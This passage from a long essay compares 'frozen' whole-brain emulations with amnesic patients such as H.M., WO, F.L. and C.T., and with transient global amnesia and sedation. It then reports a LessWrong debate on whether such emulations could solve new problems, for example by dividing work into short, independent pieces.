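His perception was good too. In one test, he had to find a face in each of 44 confusing patterns of black and white patches and judge the person's sex and approximate age. He got 40 right, while eight men of about his age averaged 36, and he finished faster than any of them. He could repeat and rephrase complicated sentences, and he understood jokes that depended on double meanings. He also did crosswords every day. *H.M.'s personal crossword puzzles* (Skotko, Rubin and Tupler, 2008) reports that he made few spelling errors in them and that judges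 found some of his answers more convincing than the official ones.

H.M. could adjust to feedback during a task. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the current rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After ten correct answers in a row, the examiner changes the rule without warning. In 1962 H.M. completed all six stages in 84 cards. He rarely persisted with an old rule, and Milner and colleagues suspect that forgetting helped him to drop it. Afterwards, he believed he had followed the same rule throughout.

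The lever-choosing network adapted in a similar way through its activity alone. But H.M.'s frontal cortex could still change its synapses during the test, so his success does not show that activity alone was enough.

### Keeping hold of a thought

H.M. could repeat six digits in the order he heard them, or five in reverse. This was a little low for someone of his intelligence but did not indicate amnesia. Scoville and Milner found that their most forgetful patients could retain a three-digit number for several minutes if nobody interrupted them, but forgot it once their attention moved to something else. During testing, H.M. likewise forgot each task as soon as he started the next.

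He also had great difficulty remembering faces he had just seen. After looking at photographs of 12 faces, he was poor at picking them out of a group of 25 only 90 seconds later. When he had to do another task during the delay, his choices were no better than chance.

Other patients with damage to the same region follow this pattern. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* (2024) cites experiments in which such patients recalled short sequences of three-letter words as well as healthy people did after delays of up to 12 seconds. More recently, researchers have debated whether the hippocampus also contributes to working memory in demanding tasks. H.M., for example, did badly at finding a simple shape hidden in a tangle of lines. Milner and colleagues wondered whether keeping one shape in mind while searching another had overloaded his short-term memory, though he may have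 had this weakness before his operation.

### Life without yesterday

Half an hour after eating lunch with Milner, H.M. could not remember that he had eaten. He read the same magazines repeatedly without finding them familiar. His mother had to tell him where the lawnmower was, even if he had used it the day before.

In 1966 H.M.'s mother was in hospital for a minor operation, and his father took him to visit her three times within a week. Hours after the third visit, on the way to Boston for tests, H.M. could not remember any of the visits. He felt uneasy and thought something might be wrong with one of his parents, but he did not know which. The researchers repeatedly explained the situation, but by the next day he had forgotten it and no longer felt uneasy. Because his mother always packed his suitcase, he assumed she had done so this time.

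On three nights of that stay, he rang for the nurse and asked, with many apologies, where he was and how he had got there. He once remarked, "Every day is alone in itself." On the drive home he confidently directed the researchers to a street he knew well, which turned out to be where he had lived before his operation.

H.M. lived with his parents and later with other carers. He was courteous and kept himself neat, but needed reminding to shave. After his father died, he spent weekdays at a rehabilitation centre doing simple repetitive work. After six months, he could not describe the work. He took part in research for 53 years. Suzanne Corkin worked with him for most of that time, but he never learned who she was, as she recalls in NOVA's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember*. He had some idea of what the research was for. He joked about their roles, "I'm living and you're learning," according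 to Munoz (2014), which reports on a lecture by Corkin.

### Skills he learned without knowing it

In 1962 Milner reported that H.M. could learn a new skill, drawing a line between two outlines of a star while seeing his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Most people find this hard at first because the mirror reverses some of their movements. *The Nature of Amnesia* (Corkin, 2013) reports that his errors fell over three days, although he did not remember practising. Later tests showed that he retained this kind of skill for almost a year. He learned some other movements more slowly than healthy people, perhaps because of his damaged cerebellum.

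H.M. also showed priming, in which encountering something once makes it easier to recognise or produce later, whether or not the person remembers the first encounter. Milner and colleagues showed him 20 drawings, each starting as a few broken lines and gaining more until he could name it. He made 21 errors. An hour later he did not remember taking the test, but he made only 11 errors when they repeated it. Healthy men cut their errors by 78% on average, compared with his 48%, but they could remember the names of the objects and use them as guesses.

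Priming did not always work for H.M. with words that were new to him. *Impaired word-stem completion priming but intact perceptual identification priming with novel words* (Postle and Corkin, 1998) tested him on words that had come into common use after 1965. Reading one of these words made it easier for him to identify it when it later flashed briefly on a screen. But it did not make him more likely to think of the word when he saw its first three letters, although reading a word he had known before his operation did have this effect. Priming of this second kind probably requires the word to be in a person's vocabulary already.

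H.M. found it much harder to learn a route than a movement. Healthy people mastered a tabletop maze with 28 choices in fewer than 25 attempts, but H.M. did not improve in 215. The researchers then covered most of the maze, leaving a route short enough to fit into his immediate memory. He still needed 155 attempts to complete it three times in a row without a mistake. Some of this learning lasted, since he relearned the route much faster six days later.

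### The facts he picked up over decades

H.M. drew an accurate floor plan of a bungalow his family had moved into five years after his operation. By then he had lived there for eight years and walked through its rooms thousands of times. He drew the plan again in 1977, three years after moving out. In 1968 he recognised President Kennedy on a coin and knew that Kennedy had been assassinated, but could say nothing more about the killing.

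*Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia* (O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin, 2004) reports tests from 2002, when H.M. was 76, of what he knew about people who had become famous before and after his operation. The researchers gave him first names and asked for whatever surname came to mind. The next day, they added a description of each person. In a separate test, he had to choose the famous name from a pair and say what he knew about that person. *Puzzling Thoughts for H.M.* (Skotko, Kensinger and colleagues, 2004) describes testing his knowledge with crosswords.

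| Test | H.M., knowledge from before the operation | H.M., knowledge from after it | Healthy people, knowledge from after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surnames given in response to a first name | 18 of 35 | 12 of 35 | not tested |
| Surnames given with a description as well | 33 of 35 | 23 of 35 | not tested |
| Famous names chosen correctly from pairs | 92% | 88% | 94% |
| Facts given per famous name recognised | 1.35 | 0.76 | 1.54 |
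| Crossword squares filled in correctly | 86% | 22% | 66% |

H.M. knew that John Glenn had been in a rocket and that Lee Harvey Oswald had killed the president. His improvement when given descriptions suggests that he had linked some names to facts, and had not merely become used to hearing a first name and a surname together. But the figures for surnames overstate what he knew, because O'Kane and colleagues chose people whose faces he had already picked out as famous in earlier tests. The 22% in the crossword is also misleading, because it came entirely from a few easy clues about older knowledge that the researchers had mixed in to keep him from getting frustrated.

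In another crossword, the clues were about events after H.M.'s operation, but he had known the answers before it. For example, the answer to a clue about a childhood disease that the Salk vaccine treated was "polio". H.M. saw the correct answers after each attempt, and his score rose from about 20% to 45% over five days. Six months later, he started again at 20% and improved by a similar amount. Skotko and colleagues suggest that he could learn a new fact more easily, at least for a while, if he could attach it to something he already knew. This might also explain how he learned about Kennedy, who had been in Congress since before the operation.

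### His childhood memories

Milner and colleagues thought that H.M.'s early memories were intact and that he was vague only about the last year or two before the operation. He could talk about his schooldays, an early girlfriend and his old jobs. But when researchers later asked him about particular events, he mostly answered with general knowledge. Asked for a favourite memory of his mother, he replied that she was just his mother, and he could not describe any event with her from a specific time and place.

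Steinvorth, Levine and Corkin (2005) studied H.M. and another patient, W.R., and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Medial temporal lobe structures are needed to re-experience remote autobiographical memories*. On this view, H.M. still knew the facts of his early life but could no longer relive its events. It is hard to be sure the operation caused this, because nobody had tested such memories beforehand, and he was in his seventies by the time of the later tests.

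### Imagination and creativity

If the hippocampus helps people relive events, it might also help them imagine events that never happened. In 2007 Hassabis and colleagues asked five amnesic patients with hippocampal damage to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay. Four of the five described scattered fragments instead of a coherent place. The team proposed that the hippocampus assembles the parts of a scene into one space, whether the person is remembering or imagining. *Memory as Social Glue* mentions that the amnesic patient K.C. cannot imagine personal events either, but his brain damage is widespread.

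Larry Squire's group disagreed. In 2010 they reported that patients whose damage seemed confined to the hippocampus could imagine future events in as much detail as healthy people. In 2015 they reported that such patients also constructed scenes normally, while doing badly on every memory test. The results may conflict because some patients in the first experiment had damage outside the hippocampus that scans did not detect. Another possible reason is that someone describing a scene has to remember which parts they have already included.

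*Deciding what is possible and impossible following hippocampal damage in humans* reduces the second problem by showing people pictures. The six patients had hippocampi about a fifth smaller than those of healthy people. They were as good as healthy people at spotting an absurd object, such as an elephant with butterflies for ears, but worse at spotting an impossible space, such as an endless staircase. Both judgements made similar demands on memory, so the result supports the view that the hippocampus helps to construct scenes, although six patients with one rare disease are not enough to confirm it.

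Duff and colleagues found in 2013 that patients with hippocampal damage also scored lower than healthy people on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. In these tests, people do things like list unusual uses for an everyday object or turn a simple shape into an original drawing. Duff and colleagues think the hippocampus helps to combine existing ideas quickly into new ones. Forgetting earlier answers would also put patients at a disadvantage when listing uses, but this is a less convincing explanation for the drawings, which stay in front of them.

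### Where the comparison with an emulation fails

H.M. lost much of his hippocampus, but synapses in the rest of his brain kept changing for another 55 years. A fully frozen emulation has an intact, connected hippocampus, but no synapse in the emulation can change lastingly. A fixed-wiring emulation loses less than either, because its hippocampus can still store new memories by LTP.

| Ability | H.M. as a guide to a fully frozen emulation | H.M. as a guide to a fixed-wiring emulation |
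| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning, language and perception | Perhaps too hopeful | Fair |
| Holding a thought through distraction | Could be wrong in either direction | Too gloomy |
| Remembering the day's events | Fair after the first few minutes | Too gloomy |
| Learning facts and places over years | Too hopeful | Probably too gloomy at first, uncertain later |
| Learning skills over days | Too hopeful | Fair, or slightly too gloomy |
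| Priming after an hour | Too hopeful | Fair |
| Reliving old events | Too gloomy | Too gloomy |
| Imagination and creativity | Probably too gloomy | Too gloomy |
| Hunger, pain and fear | Too gloomy about feeling them, too hopeful about staying calm | The same |

H.M.'s IQ is good evidence that a person can reason without storing new events in the hippocampus. It is weaker evidence that a person can reason with every synapse frozen, because his cortex may have used LTP to keep track of a long problem. The experiment in which mice kept adapting with plasticity blocked only partly addresses this concern, because plasticity was blocked in just one region.

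It is harder to judge how a fully frozen emulation would handle distraction. A healthy person who looks away from a task for two minutes may be able to resume it because of continued activity in the hippocampus, short-term plasticity or the early stage of LTP. The emulation would have the first two, so it might cope with brief interruptions that made H.M. lose track. If healthy people depend on early LTP, the emulation would do no better than H.M. It could even do worse if his cortex was using rapid synaptic changes to hold the six digits he could repeat.

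H.M.'s case is most misleading as a guide to an emulation's skills. He improved at mirror drawing from one day to the next because the parts of his brain that control movement could still learn. A fully frozen emulation might improve a little during a session, but after a rest it would be as clumsy as when it started. It would also lack H.M.'s hour-long priming. An emulation with only its wiring fixed could probably learn mirror drawing, but nobody knows whether it would keep the skill for a year, as H.M. did.

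A fully frozen emulation would also lack the slow learning that made H.M.'s life easier. During his tests at MIT, he began closing his eyes for touch tests without being asked, because examiners had told him to do so earlier in the day. He came to know his house, and two months after his father died, he was dimly aware of the death. A fully frozen emulation could live in a house for eight years and never learn where the kitchen was. It would have one advantage over H.M., though. If the person knew before the scan that the emulation would be frozen, it would begin every run knowing that it could not form lasting memories, and it could write everything down from the start.

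A fixed-wiring emulation should remember the day's events much better than H.M. did. It could remember its lunch, follow a conversation after an interruption and probably find its way back to a room. The comparison is less certain over weeks, because H.M.'s cortex could grow new connections, which may be how he eventually learned the floor plan of his home. A fixed-wiring emulation could not grow them.

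Neither kind of frozen emulation should lose old personal memories as H.M. did, because the scan would record the hippocampus and its connections. The experiments on imagination are also less worrying than they first appear. If Hassabis and colleagues are right that patients fail because they lack the structure that assembles scenes, an emulation would still have it. If Squire's group is right, people with hippocampal damage can still imagine scenes. A fully frozen emulation would have trouble imagining them only if joining ideas that have never been together requires rapid, lasting changes in synapses. Studying these patients cannot show whether it does, because their injuries removed both the structure and its plasticity.

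H.M.'s good temper is a poor guide to how an emulation would feel. He rarely mentioned hunger, and he did not complain about electric shocks that other people found painful. Milner and colleagues suspected that losing his amygdala might explain why his body did not react to the shocks. His family saw no change in his personality after the operation, so he may always have been placid. But an emulation with a working amygdala could be far more frightened than he was to find itself in a strange place with no memory of getting there.

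## Which patients does a frozen emulation resemble most?

A few patients resemble a frozen emulation more closely than H.M. does, because he lost brain tissue. Their brains look normal or nearly normal on a scan, and they can take in new information but lose it within minutes, hours or days.

### Forgetting after 90 minutes

In 2005 a 38-year-old British man known as WO had root-canal treatment under local anaesthetic. *Profound anterograde amnesia following routine anaesthetic and dental procedure* (Burgess and Chadalavada, 2015) reports that he had something like a prolonged faint at the time and then stopped forming lasting memories. Medical Xpress' *Researchers say memory-loss case 'like nothing we have ever seen before'* (2015) reports that he remembers nothing for longer than 90 minutes. He knows who he is and his personality has not changed, but every day he thinks it is the day of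 his dental appointment. He relies on an electronic diary to find out what has happened since. For the first month, according to IFLScience, he could remember things for only about 10 minutes.

Doctors found no damage to WO's hippocampus. Unlike H.M., he also fails to retain new skills, so his problem may lie in something that every kind of lasting memory needs. Burgess suggests a fault in protein synthesis, which late LTP depends on, partly because WO forgets at about the time this synthesis becomes important. Burgess calls this speculation and says there is not enough evidence to blame the anaesthetic or the dental work.

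If the suggestion is right, WO's early LTP would work and then fade, so he does not match either kind of frozen emulation. A fully frozen emulation would forget an event within minutes, and a fixed-wiring emulation should still remember it after 90 minutes. The emulation most like WO would include early LTP and its decay but leave out late LTP.

His amnesia might instead be functional, meaning that the symptoms are real but doctors can find no brain damage that explains them. Psychological stress often contributes to such cases. Live Science's *Forget Me Not* reports that WO was first diagnosed with psychogenic amnesia, although he had suffered no obvious trauma. Burgess and Chadalavada found no psychological explanation. They group him with four earlier patients who learned successfully and then forgot everything within hours or days, and they suspect a shared biological cause.

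Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2012) classify similar patients differently. In *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, they describe a young woman who, for more than 15 years after a whiplash injury, could retain new information for only one to four hours. They count her amnesia as functional. They also describe Mrs D., a patient of the psychologist Pierre Janet. After an emotional shock, she forgot new facts within two or three minutes but could still speak well and reason correctly. Outwardly, she closely resembles a fully frozen emulation. But Janet thought the cause was psychological, and if he was right, her case reveals little about what a brain can do when its synapses cannot change.

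### Losing each day overnight

F.L. hit her head in a car accident in 2005, when she was 48. She said that her memory was normal during the day but that sleep erased each day's events. *Losing memories overnight* (Smith, Frascino and colleagues, 2010) found that she did moderately well on material from the same day but remembered none of the material she knew was from earlier days. The researchers then secretly mixed pictures from earlier days with pictures from that day. *The woman whose new memories are erased each night* (Jarrett, 2010) reports that she recognised the older pictures as well as healthy people did.

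F.L. had therefore stored the memories. Her brain scan was normal, and Smith and colleagues concluded that her amnesia was functional. They thought the film *50 First Dates*, in which a woman loses her memories every night after a car accident, might have influenced it. F.L. said she had not seen the film, though its lead was her favourite actress.

The researchers did not think F.L. was faking. Healthy people asked to fake the same problem grew more confident in their answers with repeated testing, while F.L. grew less confident. She also had trouble learning movements, and they did not. She kept her memories if she stayed awake for 36 hours or slept only a few hours at a time. Waking to an alarm every three and a half hours then let her remember from one day to the next, which suggests that her problem was probably not a failure to store memories.

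F.L. is therefore a poor model for a frozen emulation, but her case suggests how to test one. An emulation that had read about its own limits might expect to forget, and might then report less than it had stored. Testers could check for this by mixing old material with new without announcing it, as Smith and colleagues did. The same method could help distinguish functional amnesia from a failure of storage in patients like WO.

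*Mild Traumatic Brain Injury and Functional Amnesia* notes that functional amnesia usually affects old personal memories and leaves new learning mostly intact. F.L. is an exception, and WO would be too. In a second review, *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia*, Staniloiu and Markowitsch add that newer scanning methods sometimes reveal subtle changes in these patients' nerve fibres. A normal scan is therefore weak evidence that a patient's brain is working normally.

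A patient known as C.T. also loses each day's memories when she sleeps, but she has a visible injury. In 2020, when she was 16, surgeons removed most of a tumour that had grown around her fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals out of the hippocampus. *Sleep Differentially and Profoundly Impairs Recall Memory in a Patient with Fornix Damage* (Matorina, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) reports that her hippocampus is of normal size. In the afternoon she could say what she had eaten for breakfast. After a night's sleep or a nap, she woke expecting to be in hospital, just after her operation.

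Matorina and colleagues showed C.T. and ten healthy people an episode of the detective series *Poirot*, followed by a 100-minute break. The participants napped during the break on one day and stayed awake on another, after watching a different episode. C.T. recalled some of the story after staying awake, though less than the others. After a nap she recalled nothing, did not recognise the researcher and did not remember hearing of *Poirot*. The researchers repeated the experiment about two weeks later with the episodes swapped and got the same result.

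Her memory is not normal even while she is awake. She scored near the bottom of the range for her age when recalling a list of words after 25 minutes. It is unclear whether sleep destroys her memories or only makes them inaccessible. The nap had no reliable effect on her answers to illustrated multiple-choice questions about the episodes, so she may have kept some information that she could not recall unaided, but she may also have guessed well from the pictures.

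C.T. is still a useful guide to how someone might manage if they could remember only the current day. She could complete a school assignment in one session, but if she slept before finishing, she forgot both the assignment and her progress. She wrote letters to herself about her decisions, including those about education and relationships. Some slower learning may have continued, because after about two years she gradually stopped expecting to wake up in hospital, an adjustment that a fully frozen emulation would never make.

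### Forgetting too quickly in epilepsy

Some people with epilepsy learn normally and pass a standard memory test half an hour later, but then forget unusually fast. Doctors call this accelerated long-term forgetting. It is especially common in transient epileptic amnesia, a form of epilepsy in which seizures cause short attacks of memory loss.

*Accelerated Long-Term Forgetting Can Become Apparent Within 3–8 Hours of Wakefulness* followed 11 such patients and 16 healthy people who learned word lists in the morning. The patients did as well as the healthy people after 30 minutes, but fell behind three to eight hours after learning. Neither group forgot any further words during the first night. *Sleep-dependent memory consolidation and accelerated forgetting* also found that patients did worse than healthy people after a day awake but not after a night's sleep. Sleep helped both groups equally,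 so poor consolidation during sleep does not seem to cause the forgetting.

These patients are probably the best human comparison for a fixed-wiring emulation, because they learn normally and lose only part of what they learned. The emulation may remember better than they do during its first day, because preventing new connections in the mouse experiments did not clearly harm memory within eight hours, and epilepsy can disturb the brain in other ways. But the patients show that a memory test after half an hour can miss a serious problem, so anyone testing a fixed-wiring emulation would have to test it again after a day and after a week.

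### A natural run of a few hours

In November 1957 a 55-year-old schoolteacher, Mr H., went to meet his daughter in a department store. He left the family for a short time, and about 35 minutes later someone found him bewildered and asking where he was. He kept repeating the same questions. *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* reports that his memory began to return that evening and was normal the next day, except that he could not remember the hours of confusion.

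Doctors now call this transient global amnesia. Each year it affects 3 to 8 people in every 100,000, mostly between the ages of 50 and 70. *Guideline "Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)" of the German Society of Neurology* (Sander, Bartsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that people can retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds during an attack. That is close to what a fully frozen emulation might manage, so an attack is a natural experiment in what an ordinary adult can do while storing almost nothing new.

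Sander and colleagues put the average attack at six to eight hours. *Factors determining recurrence in transient global amnesia* found a median of 4.5 hours in 93 patients and identified a trigger, such as stress or exercise, for 73% of attacks. In *Time trends, frequency, characteristics and prognosis of short‐duration transient global amnesia*, 32% of one recent English group and 12% of an Italian group had attacks lasting less than an hour. By definition, an attack ends within 24 hours. In *Prolonged Transient Global Amnesia*, Yong and Camara-Lemarroy (2023) describe a 66-year-old woman whose amnesia lasted 72 hours, but her diagnosis remains controversial.

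During an attack, patients stay awake and alert, and they always know who they are. *Forgetting the Unforgettable* lists language, calculation, spatial skills and abstract reasoning among the abilities they keep. Most doctors think working memory survives too, although *Working memory and executive functions in transient global amnesia* (2003) notes that few earlier studies had tested this in detail. Patients can also cook, drive and walk around familiar places.

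Skilled performances are harder to interpret. In 1980, Byer and Crowley published a case of musical performance during transient global amnesia. A teaching case from the medical education site Resus describes a 59-year-old violinist who played to a high standard in an orchestra and then could not remember the concert. For two hours he asked "Where are we?" about every 30 seconds. According to Katie Couric Media's *A Blank-Slate Brain*, the journalist Katie Couric walked off stage at a festival with no memory of the panels she had just taken part in. She also did not know the year or remember that she had a new granddaughter.

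But an attack also blocks memories from before it began, often for the preceding hours or days. The violinist could have played with a normal memory and forgotten the concert when his attack started afterwards, and the same is true of Couric's panels. To show that someone performed during an attack, a witness would have to notice the amnesia before or during the performance. Even then, playing a familiar piece or driving a familiar route depends mostly on old skills, so it would be weak evidence that a fully frozen emulation could do unfamiliar work for several hours.

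Many patients are distressed. Sander and colleagues describe them as perplexed and troubled, and attribute some of this to their having no memory of the hours or days before the attack. *Forgetting the Unforgettable* mentions that some fear they are dying. A frozen emulation might be calmer if it remembered agreeing to the scan, but a fully frozen one would forget each explanation of its situation within minutes and might ask for it again in the same words.

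Nobody knows what causes the attacks. Scans one to three days later often show tiny spots in the hippocampus, which disappear without lasting damage. Sander and colleagues mention a computer model in which signals stop crossing synapses in the hippocampus. If that happens in patients, they lose some of their ongoing brain activity as well as the ability to store its results. An emulation would then have better access to old memories than these patients do. It may still reason less well than they or H.M. could, because their cortex can presumably still change.

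### Sedation and blackouts

Midazolam is a sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. Doctors often give it before uncomfortable procedures such as endoscopy. A patient may answer questions, follow instructions and complain of discomfort, then remember little or nothing of it. Midazolam does not usually erase memories from before the injection, so in this respect it resembles freezing more closely than transient global amnesia does. But it also makes people drowsy, slows their reactions and weakens their attention, any of which could explain why a sedated patient reasons badly.

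An alcohol blackout is a period of heavy drinking that the drinker later cannot remember, although they were awake and may have talked, travelled or argued. In an experiment that Goodwin and colleagues published in 1970, ten men drank about half a litre of bourbon over four hours while the researchers showed them toys and scenes from films. Two minutes after seeing these, most of the men could recall them, but half remembered nothing after 30 minutes or the next day. Alcohol also harms judgement, speech and coordination, so a drinker's behaviour during a blackout is a bad guide to how sensibly a frozen emulation would behave.

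General anaesthesia can weaken memories formed before it starts. In *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans*, people remembered material less well if they received the anaesthetic propofol soon after learning it. The effect seemed to reach back 30 to 60 minutes. A computer could pause an emulation without this loss by saving all the neural activity and the short-term state of every synapse. The emulation would then resume in the middle of the same thought.

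### Why drugs and injuries cannot isolate plasticity

A person taking a drug that stopped lasting synaptic change and did nothing else would be a good model of a fully frozen emulation. Drugs that block NMDA receptors might seem suitable. These receptors are channels that open when a signal reaches an already active neuron, letting in the calcium that starts the most familiar kind of LTP. Ketamine blocks them, which prevents much new synaptic strengthening.

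But NMDA receptors also carry some of the current that excites the neuron. They close slowly, which helps groups of neurons keep firing, so ketamine interferes with one of the ways a brain may hold an item in working memory. It distorts perception and makes thinking less clear even at doses too low to cause unconsciousness. This could be because thought needs rapid LTP or because the neurons have lost part of their normal input, and we can't tell which from the drug's effects on behaviour.

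Animal experiments have the same problem. In *Anesthetics fragment hippocampal network activity, alter spine dynamics, and affect memory consolidation*, researchers anaesthetised mice that had just learned the new location of a hidden platform in a pool. Two drug mixtures, one containing ketamine and one containing midazolam, impaired the memory. Both also disturbed activity in the hippocampus long after the anaesthesia had ended, and the ketamine mixture affected the turnover of spines particularly strongly. *Sevoflurane-induced amnesia is associated with inhibition of hippocampal cell ensemble activity* likewise notes that anaesthetics inhibit both LTP in the hippocampus and the activity of its neurons.

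Injuries are no more selective. C.T.'s operation, for example, damaged some of the hippocampus's connections to the rest of the brain. Blocking CaMKII with light in the trained mice was more precise but affected only one region.

In an emulation, the two roles of the NMDA receptor would be separate parts of the program. One part would calculate the current through the receptor and another would update the synapse's strength, for instance by

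new strength = old strength + r × change

where "change" is what the rule for LTP or long-term depression prescribes and r is a learning rate. Setting r to zero everywhere stops lasting changes in strength and leaves the current as it was. No doctor can do that to a patient.

The table shows how an emulation would behave if it were like the people with each condition. It leaves out F.L. because she had stored the memories she could not report. Transient global amnesia is the closest match for a fully frozen emulation, except that patients also lose older memories. No patient matches a fixed-wiring emulation well, and the two conditions listed for it probably make its first day look worse than it would be.

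| Condition | Closest kind of emulation | After a minute | After an hour | After a day | After a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transient global amnesia | Fully frozen | Follows a conversation | Uses old skills but repeats questions | Has no memory of earlier events in the run | No prediction, because attacks end sooner |
| Midazolam sedation | Fully frozen, but drowsy | Answers and follows instructions | Remembers little or nothing of what happened | No prediction, because the drug wears off | No prediction |
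| Alcohol blackout | Fully frozen, but with poor judgement | Remembers what it has just seen | Has forgotten it | No prediction, because the alcohol wears off | No prediction |
| WO's amnesia | Between the two, with early LTP but no late LTP | Normal | Normal | Remembers only the last 90 minutes | Has learned no new facts or skills |
| C.T.'s amnesia | Fixed-wiring, if sleep disrupts its new memories | Normal in conversation | Remembers a story, but less fully than most people | Remembers the day until it sleeps | Cannot recall events from earlier days |
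| Accelerated forgetting in epilepsy | Fixed-wiring | Normal | Normal | Has forgotten more than most people would | Still remembers less than most people would |

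## Could a frozen emulation solve problems that were new to it?

People can cook and drive during an amnesic attack, but they learned those skills before it. In November 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong argued about whether a frozen emulation could also do unfamiliar work. The argument began with a plan by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to produce human emulations before 2040. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he discusses the plan with Anders Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and the organiser, and readers reply in the comments. The organiser was interested because emulated researchers might work on making advanced AI safe much faster than living ones could.

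### Fast answers and slow ones

Davidad argues from reaction times that an emulation can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so each neuron involved must react even more quickly. In that time a chemical can cross the tiny gap at a synapse but can't travel much further, so the rest of the process must be electrical. Voltage differences in brain tissue exist only across membranes. A model of the membranes and synapses should therefore reproduce quick thinking, provided it includes the many kinds of protein in them. Davidad estimated about a 70% chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle.

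Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also writes about AI risk, objected that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes rather than three seconds, and may need lasting changes in synapses. Without them, an emulation might manage only tasks that the brain had already learned to do automatically. Another reader pointed out that some learning happens outside synapses. For example, the worm *C. elegans* resets its preferred temperature by changing the signalling inside a neuron, a process that takes several hours and requires new proteins.

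Davidad largely agreed about the limits, replying that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The organiser recalled him comparing them to H.M., but they would be fully frozen, so they would lack even H.M.'s ability to learn skills. Davidad thought they might still be able to do hard intellectual work if people could divide it into short, independent pieces, but he was very uncertain. He added that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought the inability to learn would make emulations useless for reducing those dangers.

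Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make AI safer, agreed that people can think flexibly without changing their synapses. For example, he said, someone who has never imagined an upside-down purple tree can immediately say whether its leaves are above or below its trunk, because they can combine things they already know. But Byrnes thought that GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, could do this kind of thinking about as well as a person. He thought it lacked the human ability to work something out over days or weeks, which he believed depended on permanent changes in synapses.

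Byrnes's main example was an emulation of the physicist Edward Witten. Even if it could no longer learn, it would still know much more string theory than GPT-4, but Byrnes thought it could not write groundbreaking papers as Witten does, because it could not build new knowledge on top of new knowledge.

This could be a severe limit. Working memory holds only about four items, but experts can treat a complicated idea as a single item after enough practice. As a rough calculation, if each idea in a new field depends on three simpler ones that are also new, an idea four levels up depends on 81 basic ones (3⁴). A student who has studied the field for months can think of that idea as one item, but a fully frozen emulation that first met the field after its scan would have to work through the definitions again each time.

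A frozen emulation might not always need to solve a new problem from scratch. It could use results it had proved earlier and forgotten, just as mathematicians often use theorems whose proofs they have never read and programmers use code that other people wrote. Deciding which result to try to prove next would be harder, since that usually takes some understanding of the whole problem.

### A medallist at the exam door

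As a test case, one participant in the discussion imagined scanning a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the door of the exam room and having the emulation take the exam without synaptic plasticity. The participant thought the emulation would do about as well as the student, and remembered Neel Nanda, a former medallist, describing how he would concentrate hard until an answer suddenly appeared. This recollection is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and people can't observe what their own synapses are doing.

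Byrnes had no strong opinion about the exam. He thought the medallist had done much of the work during the months of study beforehand, so the emulation might get a decent score. His view on this question was close to davidad's.

The exam would still be hard for a mind that forgets. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each. If the emulation kept new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, like people with transient global amnesia, it would forget its recent thoughts between 30 and 180 times during one problem. It could write down its calculations, as contestants do, but they rarely write down why they gave up on one approach or why another seemed promising.

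The brain may also have forms of memory that last for hours and then disappear. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes how animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. Adaikkan and Rosenblum found two chemical changes in neurons that may explain this. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste; one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. Byrnes suspects that a similar process makes an idea someone thought about three hours ago easier to recall than one they last thought about yesterday. This is a guess, as he couldn't find the research he half remembered. If he is right, an emulation with only short-term plasticity would lack a kind of recall that helps students late in an exam.

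*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate, suggesting that a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Nobody has tested this. H.M.'s coherent behaviour suggests that the estimate is too low, although his cortex could still change.

### Useful without learning?

Benson-Tilsen later suggested that an emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone, with no learning, might nonetheless be "already useful and pretty easy". In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, he argues that partial progress towards emulation would mainly help people build dangerous AI, and he lists this possibility among the ways he could be wrong. He does not say what such an emulation would be useful for, and he says he is far from an expert in neuroscience.

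Another of Benson-Tilsen's arguments favours freezing, though he does not use it for that purpose. Builders who lacked the brain's learning rules might use machine learning to find substitutes that worked. He warns that the resulting emulation could behave like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else, as the substitute rules, which no human has, altered its mind. A fully frozen emulation could not drift in this way because its synapses would stay as they were in the original person, though its judgement might still be poor after ten hours.

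### Dividing the work

Davidad's hope depends on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a complex problem by repeatedly dividing it into smaller ones. Someone must be able to solve each piece without knowing the larger problem. For example, one person might solve an equation from a physics problem without knowing that it has anything to do with physics.

If this works, short runs could add up to a great deal of thought. Suppose a problem is divided into five parts, each part is divided into five more, and so on for six rounds. That makes 15,625 pieces (5⁶). At ten minutes each, they would take about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work, but thousands of copies could work on them at the same time, and no copy would need to remember anything for longer than ten minutes.

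Errors are a serious problem for this plan. If every piece must be right and each copy is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 15,625 are right is about one in six million, so other copies would have to check the work at every level. In an early experiment with the language model GPT-3, dividing problems into steps helped, but the model still got most of the harder ones wrong. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* reports that GPT-3 got 66% of simple arithmetic expressions right when it worked step by step, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With expressions nested three deep, the figures fell to 17% and 2%.

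Some problems may not divide into self-contained pieces. Dividing a problem well can also require a deep understanding of the subject, which a frozen emulation could not acquire. It might already have that understanding, but only of subjects the person knew before the scan.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

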